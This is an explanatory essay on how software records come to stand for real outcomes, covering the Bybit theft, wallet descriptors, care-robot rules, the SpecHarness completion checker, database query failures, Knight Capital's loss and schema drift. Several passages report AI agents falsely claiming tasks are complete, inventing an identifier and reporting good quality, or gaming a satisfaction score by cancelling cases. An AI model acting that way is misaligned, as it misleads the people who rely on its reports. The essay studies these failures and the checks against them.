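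Bybit kept the money in a smart contract that required signatures from at least three people. Its staff prepared and approved transactions on a website run by Safe, which supplied the contract. According to a statement by Bybit, forensic investigators found that the attackers had compromised a Safe developer's credentials, and found no sign of a break-in at Bybit itself. The attackers added code to Safe's website that did nothing unusual until one of Bybit's signers used it to approve a transfer:

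1. The signer saw a routine transfer on the website and chose to sign it.
2. The code replaced the transfer with another transaction and sent that one to the signer's wallet.
3. After the signer approved it, the code restored the details of the routine transfer but kept the new signature, so the next signer saw nothing wrong on the website.
4. Once the attackers had enough signatures, they submitted the other transaction themselves.

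That transaction also called a function with a misleading name, "transfer", in a contract that the attackers had written. The call began with the code a9059cbb, as a real token transfer does, because the code depends only on a function's name and the types of its inputs. But this function wrote an address into the first storage slot of whichever contract ran it, and moved no money.

The transaction used an option called *delegatecall*, which lets a contract run another contract's code on its own storage. In Bybit's contract, the first storage slot contained the address of the program that controlled the money. The false "transfer" replaced that address with the address of the attackers' program, which then let them empty the account.

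The website showed the signers a transfer, and the transaction's data contained a call to "transfer", but its effect was a change of control. Rivas and colleagues could only reconstruct what the signers' wallets might have displayed. Some wallets would have listed the transaction's fields but shown the call inside it as a string of digits. The most important difference was a 1 instead of a 0 in the field for the type of operation. Even that might not have alarmed anyone, because Bybit had intentionally made a similar delegatecall in January.

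Bruikman lists the Bybit theft among the losses to which blind signing contributed. Descriptors might not have prevented it. A wallet that recognised functions only by their codes would have displayed something like "Send 0", which looks harmless. The first step of the ERC-7730 procedure avoids this mistake, because no honest descriptor for a token would list the attackers' contract, so the wallet would have had no sentence to show for the call. This would have helped only if the signers had used a wallet that could decode one call inside another and had refused any transaction the wallet couldn't describe. Castillo and colleagues expect such decoding to work only with restrictions at first, especially on small devices.

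Rivas and colleagues suggest simplifying the contract. Bybit only needed to make transfers, so it could have used a contract without delegatecall, and a wallet could have described everything that contract could do. Engineers who can't write a reliable mapping for an action can sometimes remove the action instead.

### Rules for a care robot

A descriptor explains what an action does, but people may also want to specify what an agent should do. They often express this in terms such as "autonomy" and "duty of care", which no sensor measures. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, propose a five-stage process for turning such norms into requirements that software can check:

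1. List what the agent can perceive and do.
2. Work with lawyers, ethicists, users and others to turn principles into rules.
3. Check the rules for conflicts and other faults.
4. Build the rules into the agent's training and into software that limits its actions.
5. Verify that the agent's design follows the rules.

If any stage proves impossible, the developers cancel the agent, which Calinescu and colleagues consider a good outcome.

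Their example is a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. In the second stage, the developers choose a *proxy* for each principle, which is something concrete that stands for it. For example, the person's assent stands for their autonomy, and the robot can find out about assent through speech recognition. The developers then write rules in a small formal language. Two of them are, in ordinary English:

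- **R2:** When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- **R3:** When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person doesn't assent. In that case, don't call for 4 minutes.

Software that checks pairs of rules finds a conflict between these two, though both seem reasonable. Suppose someone falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. R2 requires a call by the third minute, but R3 forbids one until the fourth. Calinescu and colleagues suggest forbidding calls for only one minute. This removes the conflict, but after that minute no rule protects the person's refusal. The software can't show that a minute is long enough to respect someone's wishes, because it checks only whether the rules are compatible.

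A second tool finds a worse problem. R3 forbids the robot from calling for help when the person is unconscious, because an unconscious person can't assent. The developers had used "doesn't assent" to mean "refuses", and the two differ only when the person can't answer. To fix this, they add a condition that the person is responsive, so the robot needs a new ability to check for this, such as by asking "Are you okay?" and waiting for a reply.

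The first two rules of a refund policy could contain the same kind of mistake, for instance by defining "the customer has been repaid" as "the customer hasn't objected". The tool found the robot's mistake because the developers had also told it what the robot was for, which included getting help for people who have fallen. If nobody had listed that purpose, the rule would have passed. A proof that two descriptions fit together can't reveal a bad definition, but checking the definition against a separate statement of purpose can.

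The correction is also easy to leave out. Calinescu and colleagues omit the new condition when they describe how the robot would apply the corrected rule. They write that it prevents a call unless the person assents or the smoke alarm sounds, so a robot programmed from that description would again leave the unconscious person on the floor.

In the last stage, a tool searches a model of the robot's design for a sequence of events that breaks one of the rules. In one design, the robot finished fetching ingredients before responding to emergencies. The tool found a case in which five minutes passed between the fall and the call, although R3 allows only four.

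The rules refer to facts such as "the person assents" without specifying how the robot learns them, so a robot that mishears "no" as "yes" can satisfy every rule. Calinescu and colleagues list linking such concepts to low-level actions as an open problem. A person's consent may also last for days while the robot makes decisions in fractions of a second, so developers have to decide how often it should ask again.

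### Who decides that a task is finished

The refund agent decides when a refund is complete. *Who Holds the Pen?* (Li, Ma and colleagues, September 2026) proposes taking this decision away from agents. In the paper's system, SpecHarness, an agent can plan, act and ask to finish, but separate software determines whether it has met the specification.

SpecHarness first gives a language model the instructions that the agent will see. The model divides them into individual requirements, each linked to the sentence it came from. Requirements that software can check reliably become hard obligations, while vague or subjective ones remain advice to the agent.

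A ledger records which obligations the agent has met. The agent can't write in it, and only an approved check of the actual files or other results can change an entry. The agent's own reports and tools' success messages don't count as evidence. If the agent later edits a file, the ledger marks the earlier result as out of date, and the software has to check again. The agent can finish only when every mandatory obligation has a current pass. Until then, it gets a message identifying the unmet requirement and can try to repair its work.

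Li and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on two benchmarks. SkillsBench has 87 tasks that involve using tools and producing files. GuideBench has 1,042 tasks in which the agent must make a decision according to written guidelines. The table gives averages over the seven models:

| Measure | Agent alone | With SpecHarness |
|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench: passed the official tests | 61.1% | 73.1% |
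| SkillsBench: accepted as complete but failed the tests | 32.8% | 12.8% |
| SkillsBench: individual requirements not met | 17.4% | 9.3% |
| GuideBench: right decision | 86.2% | 91.3% |
| GuideBench: accepted as complete but wrong | 13.8% | 6.9% |

The 32.8% figure for false completions on SkillsBench looks wrong. Li and colleagues write that every agent working alone ended by claiming completion, so the share of false completions should equal the failure rate, 38.9%. The improvement would then be larger than they report.

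With GPT-5.6 Sol as the agent, SpecHarness reduced false completions on SkillsBench from 28.7% to 6.9%, compared with 20.7% when a checker examined the work only at the end and 24.1% when rules limited the agent's actions along the way. Without the protected ledger, SpecHarness's false completions rose to 25.3%, while its pass rate fell only from 85.1% to 81.6%. This suggests that the ledger mainly prevents the system from accepting bad work, and that feedback and repair account for much of the improvement in the work itself. But the versions used different amounts of computing, so the comparison can't separate these effects cleanly. The full system used about 1.5 times as many tokens as the agents alone and took about 1.2 times as long.

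In about one in eight SkillsBench runs, SpecHarness still accepted work that failed the official tests. It can enforce only the requirements it can check, and the researchers built 250 hard obligations from the 509 requirements in the 87 tasks, although one obligation can cover several requirements. The language model that extracts the requirements can also miss some. On 14 practice tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol found 77 of the 81 requirements the researchers had marked. The approval that Li and colleagues attribute to the specification therefore depends on one model's reading of it and on the checks that engineers could build.

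The evidence may also fail to show that the outcome happened. In one GuideBench task, a customer wants to cancel a booking, and the guideline requires the agent to cancel it and confirm the cancellation. SpecHarness checks the dialogue for both steps. The benchmark has nothing else to check, but with a real hotel, the dialogue might include both steps while the booking remained in the hotel's system.

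SpecHarness could make the shop's agent wait for the bank's final notice. To catch the payments to strangers, the shop would also have to add an obligation about the account holder's name and find a source for it.

### The right table and the wrong concept

A specification can help only if its words have definitions that software can use. In a study of agents that query databases, published in July 2026, Mahmud and Kandogan found that people asking for information often use words without such definitions. The study shows in more detail what goes wrong when an agent has to supply the mapping itself.

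They wrote 250 requests of the kind a business or public agency might make and kept the 236 that the data could answer. The requests covered bank records, road collisions in New York and a company's anonymised staff data. The agent received descriptions of the tables and columns, summary statistics and sample values, but no advice about how to interpret the requests. The researchers sorted the 153 queries that ran but missed the meaning of the request into five types:

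| Type of failure | Share | Request | What the agent used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison: a fixed threshold replaces a comparison with what is normal | 28% | Unusually large withdrawals | Amount above 10,000 |
| Process: a single record replaces a pattern over time | 26% | Recurring overdrafts | Balance below 0 |
| Policy: a guess replaces an official definition | 19% | Reportable transactions | Amount above 50,000 |
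| Role: a column stands for something it doesn't measure | 14% | Most demanding jobs | Number of records for each job title |
| Quantity: the calculation is wrong for the concept | 13% | Highest fatality rate | Total deaths |

In each example, the agent found a relevant table and column, so checking that a query uses the right data would not reveal the mistake. The refund agent could fail in the same way if someone asked it to list the customers who hadn't been repaid. It might select the rows whose status isn't "completed", find none, and report that everyone had been repaid.

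The researchers also found failures when the same GPT-4o agent wrote queries for requests from an existing benchmark called BIRD, rather than requests of their own. They found failures in 19 of 31 requests about finance (61%) and in 88 of 130 that the benchmark's makers had labelled as challenging (68%).

More capable models might fix some types of failure and not others. A model can learn from general knowledge that "recurring" means more than once, but it can't work out from the data which transactions a bank must report, because that depends on a rule some institution has adopted. To fix policy failures like this one, someone has to give the agent the written definition.

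Mahmud and Kandogan suggest recording definitions of this kind in a form that agents can reuse, and they give a better query for each example. Their queries also involve choices. For the fatality rate, they divide deaths at an intersection by collisions there. A city planner might want deaths per vehicle passing through, which could rank a different intersection first. For unusually large withdrawals, they select amounts more than two standard deviations above the average, but what is unusual for one customer may be routine for another.

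### Whether to believe a written mapping

These choices lead to the main objection to written mappings, that each one is a claim by its author. A mistaken or dishonest mapping looks official once it is written down. People who would have been suspicious of a string of digits may be less wary when they read "Send 40 USDC to maria.eth".

Castillo and colleagues describe several ways to exploit this. An attacker could submit a misleading descriptor to a registry. An attacker could also create a worthless token with the symbol of a real one, so that an accurate descriptor produces a false sentence. A token's name could include the words "to vitalik.eth", so that a wallet displays "Send 100 USDT to vitalik.eth" followed by the real recipient's address.

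The Ethereum registry lets anyone contribute a descriptor. Independent reviewers can vouch for it with a signed statement called an attestation, and each wallet decides which reviewers to trust. In *EIP-7730*, an online discussion of the standard, one contributor summarises the principle as "Descriptor is just data. Trust comes from attestation." If reviewers withdraw their attestations, the wallet stops using the descriptor. Another contributor replies that this isn't always enough, because a wallet should distinguish a contract nobody has described from one whose descriptor was removed as malicious. A person might reasonably risk using the first but not the second.

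This answers part of the objection. An author can still lie, but the lie is now public, and a reviewer can catch it before anyone relies on it. Reviewers have no such opportunity when a mapping exists only in an agent's weights. They can also check a description thoroughly when the program's code is public and the description covers only what the code does, as with many smart contracts. For example, they can read the code described as "Send" to see whether it sends anything.

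Reviewers can't check a claim about repayment in this way. Suppose the shop's payment provider describes its function as "refunds the customer". The provider may believe this, and an expert who read all its code might agree, because the code sends the money to the account on file. But the code doesn't determine whose account that is. An attestation would add a second opinion based on the same incomplete evidence, much as a second sensor at Warsaw could fail for the same reason as the first.

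The shop has to test the description against what happened to its customers, for example by phoning a random sample of them.

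## Keeping a mapping correct as systems change

By phoning a sample of customers, the shop can find out whether its mapping is right today. The mapping may still be wrong next month, even if nobody edits it, because it depends on records, programs and wishes that can all change. Engineers call this *drift*, and it can take several forms:

- A field gets a new use. Suppose the shop's order table has a forgotten yes-or-no field called "priority", and a developer starts using it to mark suspected fraud. An old rule that refunds priority orders first will now pay suspected fraudsters first.
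- A category splits. The shop replaces the status "closed" with two more precise ones, but an old rule still looks for "closed".
- A function changes its effect. The payment function used to return "accepted" once the bank had the payment, and now returns it once the payment is in the provider's queue.
- People change what they want. The shop used to treat store credit as a refund, and now wants customers to have cash.

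When a field is reused, a category is split or a function changes, a and c in M(a, c) stand for something different, so a rule can become wrong even though its text stays the same. When people change what they want, a and c keep their meaning, but M should return different valued categories. In all these cases, the software may keep running without an error.

### Knight Capital's reused flag

In 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after its engineers gave an old field a new use, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US markets regulator. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

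Knight's router, a program that ran on eight servers, took customers' orders and sent smaller orders to the market until it had filled each one. The router had a feature called Power Peg, which ran when a flag on an order was set to "yes". Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005, engineers moved the function that counted how many shares Power Peg had traded for an order. Without that count, Power Peg would keep trading after it had filled the order, but nobody retested the feature.

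In July 2012, Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The engineers meant to delete Power Peg and reuse its flag, so that "yes" would activate the new code instead. From 27 July, they installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check.

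On 1 August, seven servers handled the orders correctly, but on the eighth server, 212 customer orders activated Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, Power Peg sent millions of orders to the market, resulting in over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. That was about 19,000 trades for each customer order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others.

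The eighth server still used the old mapping, in which "yes" meant "run Power Peg", while the rest of Knight's system had moved to a new one. "Yes" was valid under both mappings, so checking the format of the orders would not have revealed the problem.

Knight's staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders kept arriving with the flag set to "yes", so those servers began running Power Peg too. Going back to an earlier version is a standard response to a failure, but here it returned the servers to the old meaning of the flag while incoming orders still used the new one.

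From about 8:01 that morning, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Another part of the order system had recorded that the 212 orders were filled but didn't pass this on to the router. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but hadn't connected it to anything that could stop trading. If the positions had grown at an even rate, they would have passed $2 million within a second.

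The SEC lists several checks that could have prevented or reduced the loss. A second technician could have noticed the missed server, and a retest in 2005 could have revealed that Power Peg no longer stopped. Each would have caught one mistake. Knight could also have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which would have detected the excess orders whatever their cause. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, according to an SEC press release (2013).

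### When "closed" splits in two

The refund shop faces a milder version of the problem when it makes its records more precise. Suppose it keeps a case for each customer's request, separate from the refund ledger, and marks each case "open" or "closed". A monthly summary counts every closed case as a satisfied customer. Last month the shop closed 1,250 cases. In 1,000 of them, the agent had issued a refund and marked it "completed". In 90, the customer withdrew the request. In the other 160, the shop gave up because the customer hadn't replied for 14 days.

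A developer now replaces the status "closed" with "refunded" and "cancelled". The old query still runs, but it finds no closed cases, so it counts no satisfied customers. Somebody will probably notice a zero. But if the developer uses the new statuses only for new cases, the count will fall gradually and look like a decline in service.

A program can do part of the repair. It can use the ledger to relabel each old case with a completed refund as "refunded" and any other closed case as "cancelled". It can then replace the condition "closed" with "refunded or cancelled", which requires only the information that these two statuses together replaced the old one. The program can also test the new rule, which should give the same answer as the old rule for all 1,250 cases.

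Someone still has to decide whether a customer with a cancelled case is satisfied. The old rule counted them all, but its author may never have thought about them. The shop could choose any of these rules:

| A customer is satisfied if the case is | Satisfied customers | What the shop accepts by choosing this |
|---|---|---|
| refunded or cancelled | 1,250 | The old count was what it wanted |
| refunded, or withdrawn by the customer | 1,090 | Customers who withdraw are content |
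| refunded | 1,000 | Only a refund counts, and the ledger is right |
| refunded, and the buyer has the money | 950 | Only the outcome counts, whatever the ledger shows |

An automatic tool would choose the rule in the top row, because it is the only one that reproduces the old results. That rule would also preserve a loophole that lets an agent rewarded for satisfied customers raise its score by cancelling cases. The loophole existed before the split, but it was hard to see when cancelled cases were simply labelled "closed". The middle two rules reflect different views of what people value. The last rule also needs evidence from outside the case table, and the rule for withdrawn cases needs a field that records who cancelled.

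Merging categories causes a different problem. If the shop combined "refunded" and "given store credit" into "settled", a rule that counted only cash refunds could not be translated correctly, because the new status covers both. The shop would have to recover the distinction from another record or a copy of the old data.

### How often schemas change

A database's *schema* is its layout, meaning its tables, their columns and the types of data they hold. Curino, Moon and colleagues (2008), in *Schema Evolution in Wikipedia*, studied all 171 published versions of Wikipedia's schema from April 2003 to November 2007. Of the 170 steps between versions, 94 changed the layout, or between one and two a month. The rest changed only such things as indexes, which affect speed, or documentation. The number of tables rose from 17 to 34 and columns from 100 to 242.

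The researchers also took queries from the software's August 2004 release and ran them on later versions of the database. On the last version, only 22% of the 74 kinds of query still worked, and only 2.9% of the individual queries did, because the most common kinds were among those that failed. The changes had affected at most 32% of the schema, but programs used that part heavily. One change to how the database stored old versions of articles broke over 70% of the kinds of query.

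Other systems change at very different rates. Curino and colleagues compare Wikipedia with a health management system that grew from 23 to 55 tables in 18 months, and with seven business applications whose average rose from 9.6 to 10.6 tables. *Analyzing the Adoption of Database Management Systems* (2026) describes a study that found most schemas in 195 open-source projects didn't change at all. But *An Empirical Study on the Characteristics of Database Access Bugs* (2024) cites research that found frequent schema changes in database-backed applications, with large effects on code. The studies chose different kinds of project, so Wikipedia is probably a poor guide to a typical database.

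A low rate of important changes in each database can still be a problem for an agent that uses many. If an agent depends on 20 outside services, and each independently has a 5% chance of such a change per year, there is about a 64% chance of at least one within a year.

### How much software can rewrite

To describe the changes precisely, Curino and colleagues use 11 operators, such as "add column", "rename column" and "merge table". If developers record a change in this form, software can use the record to rewrite old queries. Wikipedia's history contains 269 such operations, which we can group by their likely effect on an old query:

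| Change | Operations | Share | Likely effect on an old query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create, add or copy | 138 | 51% | It still runs |
| Rename or move | 47 | 17% | Software can substitute the new name or place |
| Delete | 80 | 30% | It fails if it used the deleted data, unless they exist elsewhere |
| Merge two tables | 4 | 1% | It needs a way to separate the old contents |

Software could therefore probably handle the structural side of about two-thirds of these operations without human input. Curino and colleagues' tool for extracting the operators from the history still needed a person's help with complicated steps.

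Programmers mostly rewrite queries by hand when a schema changes, according to *Baseline* (2025). The paper proposes a database that stores queries as sequences of operations and carries them through schema changes. To preserve a query's meaning, the database first converts the new schema back to the old one, much as the shop could turn "refunded" and "cancelled" back into "closed". The paper calls its example a partial solution because a full one would need a more general query language.

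These figures cover queries that stop running, which are the easiest failures to find. Curino and colleagues counted a query as successful if it executed, so they didn't measure how often a query still ran but no longer meant the same thing. For example, if the shop adds a column that marks test orders, an old query that counts all orders will still run, but it will now include the tests. The split of "closed" might not appear among the 94 layout changes, because it changes the values in a column and leaves the column in place. If the database stores the permitted statuses as part of the column's data type, Curino and colleagues would probably have classified the split as a change of type, which they treated as needing no correction to queries.

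### Functions that succeed with a different effect

Updates to programming languages can also change a result without causing an error. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 60 documented changes in the programming tools Python, Node.js and SQLite. One change made Python's function for adding up numbers more accurate, so adding 0.1 ten times now gives 1.0 instead of 0.9999999999999999. A program that recalculates a ledger's totals after the update may therefore get different results from the totals it stored before.

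The researchers built 73 tasks in which a program had to keep meeting the same requirement after an update. They listed possible repairs, ran them all, and measured how many of the wrong ones a check before release would let through. A check that used only typical inputs let through 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Adding one input chosen to trigger the change described in the release notes reduced this to 6.5%. The check wrongly blocked about 1% of correct repairs.

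A language model could write such inputs too. When GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, wrote up to three inputs per task from the release notes, the check passed 7.0% of wrong repairs. The researchers also asked the model to identify which inputs still required the old result. When the check used only those, it passed 15.7%, because the model often decided that the old result no longer mattered in the cases that revealed the change. The model was good at finding where the results differed but worse at deciding which result people needed. For a ledger, that decision depends on whether its purpose requires a new total to match the stored one or to be more accurate.

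The method works less well on more convincing mistakes. The researchers later added wrong repairs that matched the old program on all typical inputs, and 16.8% of these still passed with the extra input. In another experiment, models wrote whole programs instead of choosing from a list. The extra input reduced the share of wrong programs that passed from 51.7% to 11.4% for one small open model, but only from 71.3% to 48.1% for GPT-5.6-luna, which made few mistakes. All these tests also depend on somebody documenting the change. If a payment provider changes what "accepted" means without announcing it, the shop has no release note to write a test from.

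Agents have an additional problem because they choose tools by reading descriptions, which can change. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, changed the descriptions, the input format and the list of available tools, but not what the tools did. They added a program that checks each call against the current format and has the model correct any that don't match. With a small open model, accuracy rose from 71.7% to 81.3% on one test and from 58.0% to 80.5% on another. Most of the original loss of accuracy had come from adding irrelevant tools to the list.

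This repair needs no human judgement, because each tool still does what it did before. For the same reason, it wouldn't detect a change in what a payment function does if the call to it was still correctly formatted. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) tests agents under broader changes. It uses 123 tool servers, and a language model modified their code to produce several versions.

### Looking up meanings when the agent acts

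An agent may also store tool calls that worked in the past. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) warns that these records become invalid when a tool's interface changes, and that developers rarely track which version a record belongs to. Alternatively, software can look up the meaning of every call, so that meanings aren't kept in the agent's memory.

Chethan (2026), in *The Semantic Training Gap*, describes such a system for factories. Its ontology is a file of 700–770 lines that lists the factory's stations, products, types of fault, certifications and so on, along with how they are related. When an agent calls a tool, the software performs three operations:

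1. *Resolve* looks up each identifier in the current version of the ontology. If the identifier isn't there, the call doesn't run, and the agent gets a list of valid ones.
2. *Contextualize* finds what the identifier means in this factory, such as which faults and regulations apply to it. The tool uses this to build its query.
3. *Annotate* attaches that context and the ontology's version to the result, so that a later user can tell whether the result is out of date.

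The system must also maintain four invariants, or conditions that always hold while it runs. No call reaches the database with an identifier that doesn't resolve. All calls in a session use the same version of the ontology. Each question has a fixed limit on rounds of tool calls, which is three in Chethan's system. All agents in a session share the same version and the same tools.

Versions and context matter because identifiers can be the same in two places and mean different things:

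| Identifier | In the aerospace factory | In the pharmaceutical factory |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | A computer-controlled mill, 2–8 hours per job | A station that dispenses ingredients, 20–45 minutes per job |
| S4 | Bonds parts together with adhesive | Compresses powder into tablets |

Answering a query about output from S4 requires certification records in the aerospace factory and batch records in the pharmaceutical one. A list of valid identifiers isn't enough to determine which records are needed, because S4 is on both factories' lists.

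Chethan tested the system on simulated data from six industries, with 72 questions and the model Qwen3-32B. When the agent could enter any text as an identifier, it invented one in 31 cases (43%). In an earlier trial, the agent was asked about faults at the bonding station. It searched for "BOND-1", found nothing and reported excellent quality. The station's identifier was actually S4, and it had the highest rate of fault reports on the line that week. In the 72-question test, the agent with the ontology invented no identifiers and answered every question correctly.

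The 0% is partly guaranteed by the design, since the software blocks any identifier that isn't on the list. Chethan acknowledges that a plain list of permitted values would probably have removed most of the errors, but the experiment didn't test one on its own. The results without the ontology are also unclear, because Chethan's table counts 31 invented identifiers and, separately, 27 valid queries that returned nothing, while the text includes those 27 among the 31.

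More importantly for drift, the experiment never changed the ontology while the agents were working, so it didn't test the version rules, but we can still work out what they should do. If the shop had such a system, a rule that looked for "closed" after the split would produce an error and a list of the new statuses, which is much better than a count of zero. At Knight, looking up the flag's value wouldn't have helped, because "yes" was always valid. A rule that all servers must use the same version could have stopped the eighth server before it traded, if the software checked what was actually on each server.

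Keeping one version for a whole session also has a drawback. A refund can take days, so an agent that handles it in one session could still be using last week's definition of "refunded". The shop would have to decide whether a new definition applies to refunds already under way.

People have to write the ontology and agree on it. Chethan estimates that each industry takes one to three days of research, plus 4–8 hours of writing once the facts are known. The estimate comes from invented factories, all but one of which had six stations. In a real factory, someone would first have to find out what old and undocumented names refer to, and two departments might define the same term differently. Chethan's system is not designed to resolve such disagreements.

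### Monitors and the assurance-revision loop

A lookup can return the latest version of a definition that no longer fits the world. To detect this, someone has to compare the definition with what happens. Krentsel and colleagues propose an *assurance-revision loop* for this purpose. The loop begins when evidence weakens people's confidence in a system, before or after deployment. Their framework separates errors in the requirements from errors in the model of the environment.

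One source of evidence is a *monitor*, a program that continually checks whether an assumption is still true. Suppose the shop's bank has always returned failed payments within five days. The shop therefore has its agent mark a refund as "repaid" on the sixth day if nothing has come back. A monitor could raise an alert whenever a payment comes back later than that. If the bank starts taking up to eight days, the first late return will set off the alert, perhaps before any customer complains. The shop could then follow the loop's five steps:

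1. Preserve the evidence. The shop saves the return notice, the refund's history and the version of the software that handled it.
2. Find out what has to change, which could be the program, the requirements, the model of the environment, the tests or a safeguard. Here the shop still wants the same thing and the agent followed its instructions, but the assumption about the bank is out of date.
3. Revise whatever was wrong. The shop changes the assumption to eight days, and makes its test bank return some payments on the eighth day.
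4. Develop and test the program again. The old agent now fails the tests, so a developer or a coding agent makes it wait longer.
5. Release the new version gradually, with limits on the harm it can do, conditions for stopping and a tested way to recover. The shop could start with 5% of refunds and stop if a payment comes back after the eighth day.

Step 2 needs the most judgement. If a customer complained about receiving store credit, the software and the bank might both have worked as the shop assumed, in which case the requirement would have to change. Only someone with authority over the refund policy could decide that. Agents can do much of the other work, such as collecting logs, writing monitors and proposing explanations.

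A monitor can also miss errors if people derive it from the same documents as the program, because it may have the same omissions. The monitor for late returns will never detect a payment to a stranger, because the bank doesn't return those payments. Krentsel and colleagues therefore recommend adding independent measurements. The shop could count the customers who ask where their money is, a number that would rise if many payments went to the wrong people for any reason. With only 20 such payments in 1,000, though, the increase might be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

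An alert also has to lead to action. Krentsel and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how to respond to each one, for example by stopping a release or going back to an earlier version. Knight had no such response planned for its 97 e-mails. Planned responses also need testing, because Knight made its losses worse when it tried to go back to an earlier version. For a mapping, this means checking that the old program can still interpret data created under the new definitions correctly.

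After a repair, the shop should keep what it has learned without applying it too narrowly or too widely. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. The SEC criticised it for preventing only "the exact problem at hand". Krentsel and colleagues warn against applying a lesson too widely. For example, a rule that doubles a program's waiting time because an outside service is slow should end when the service recovers, and shouldn't be applied to programs that need fast answers. They suggest recording each rule's evidence, scope, owner and conditions for review. They also note that earlier attempts to store experts' knowledge as rules often failed because the rules became inconsistent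 and expensive to maintain.

Krentsel and colleagues don't test the loop as a whole. Its parts come from long experience in software engineering and security, but nobody has measured how much drift it catches in systems that agents build or run, or how much human attention it takes.

### The decisions that remain with people

The methods differ in which changes they can detect and in what people have to supply:

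| Method | Reused field | Split category | Changed function | Changed wishes | What people supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic rewriting | No | Keeps the old meaning | No | No | A record of each schema change |
| Tests based on release notes | If documented | If documented | If documented | No | The result they still require |
| Lookup at call time | If it compares versions | If the old name is gone | No | No | Agreed definitions for each version |
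| Monitors | If a measured quantity changes | If a measured quantity changes | If a measured quantity changes | No | Assumptions to watch and responses to alerts |

None of them detects a change in what people want, because such a change needn't alter any record or program. Krentsel and colleagues suggest asking people at two points. Before deployment, an agent can search for cases in which reasonable readings of the requirements lead to different actions. Cancelled cases are an example. It would have been useful to ask "Is a customer satisfied if we close the case because they didn't reply?" before anyone split the status. After deployment, the agent can ask when it meets a case unlike any that people have judged. Until someone answers, it should take only reversible actions. For example, the shop's agent might hold a payment, since the shop may not be able to recover the money once it is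 sent.

If the agent handles all the routine cases and staff see only the unusual ones, the staff get less practice and may be worse at judging the difficult refunds that reach them. They may also approve whatever the agent recommends. Krentsel and colleagues suggest asking for a person's own judgement before showing them the agent's.

An agent that asks only when a case is unusual or the written policy is ambiguous won't ask about store credit when the shop changes its mind about it. The agent has issued store credit thousands of times, and the policy is clear. The shop needs someone who is responsible for the definition of "refunded" and regularly checks whether it is still what the shop wants.
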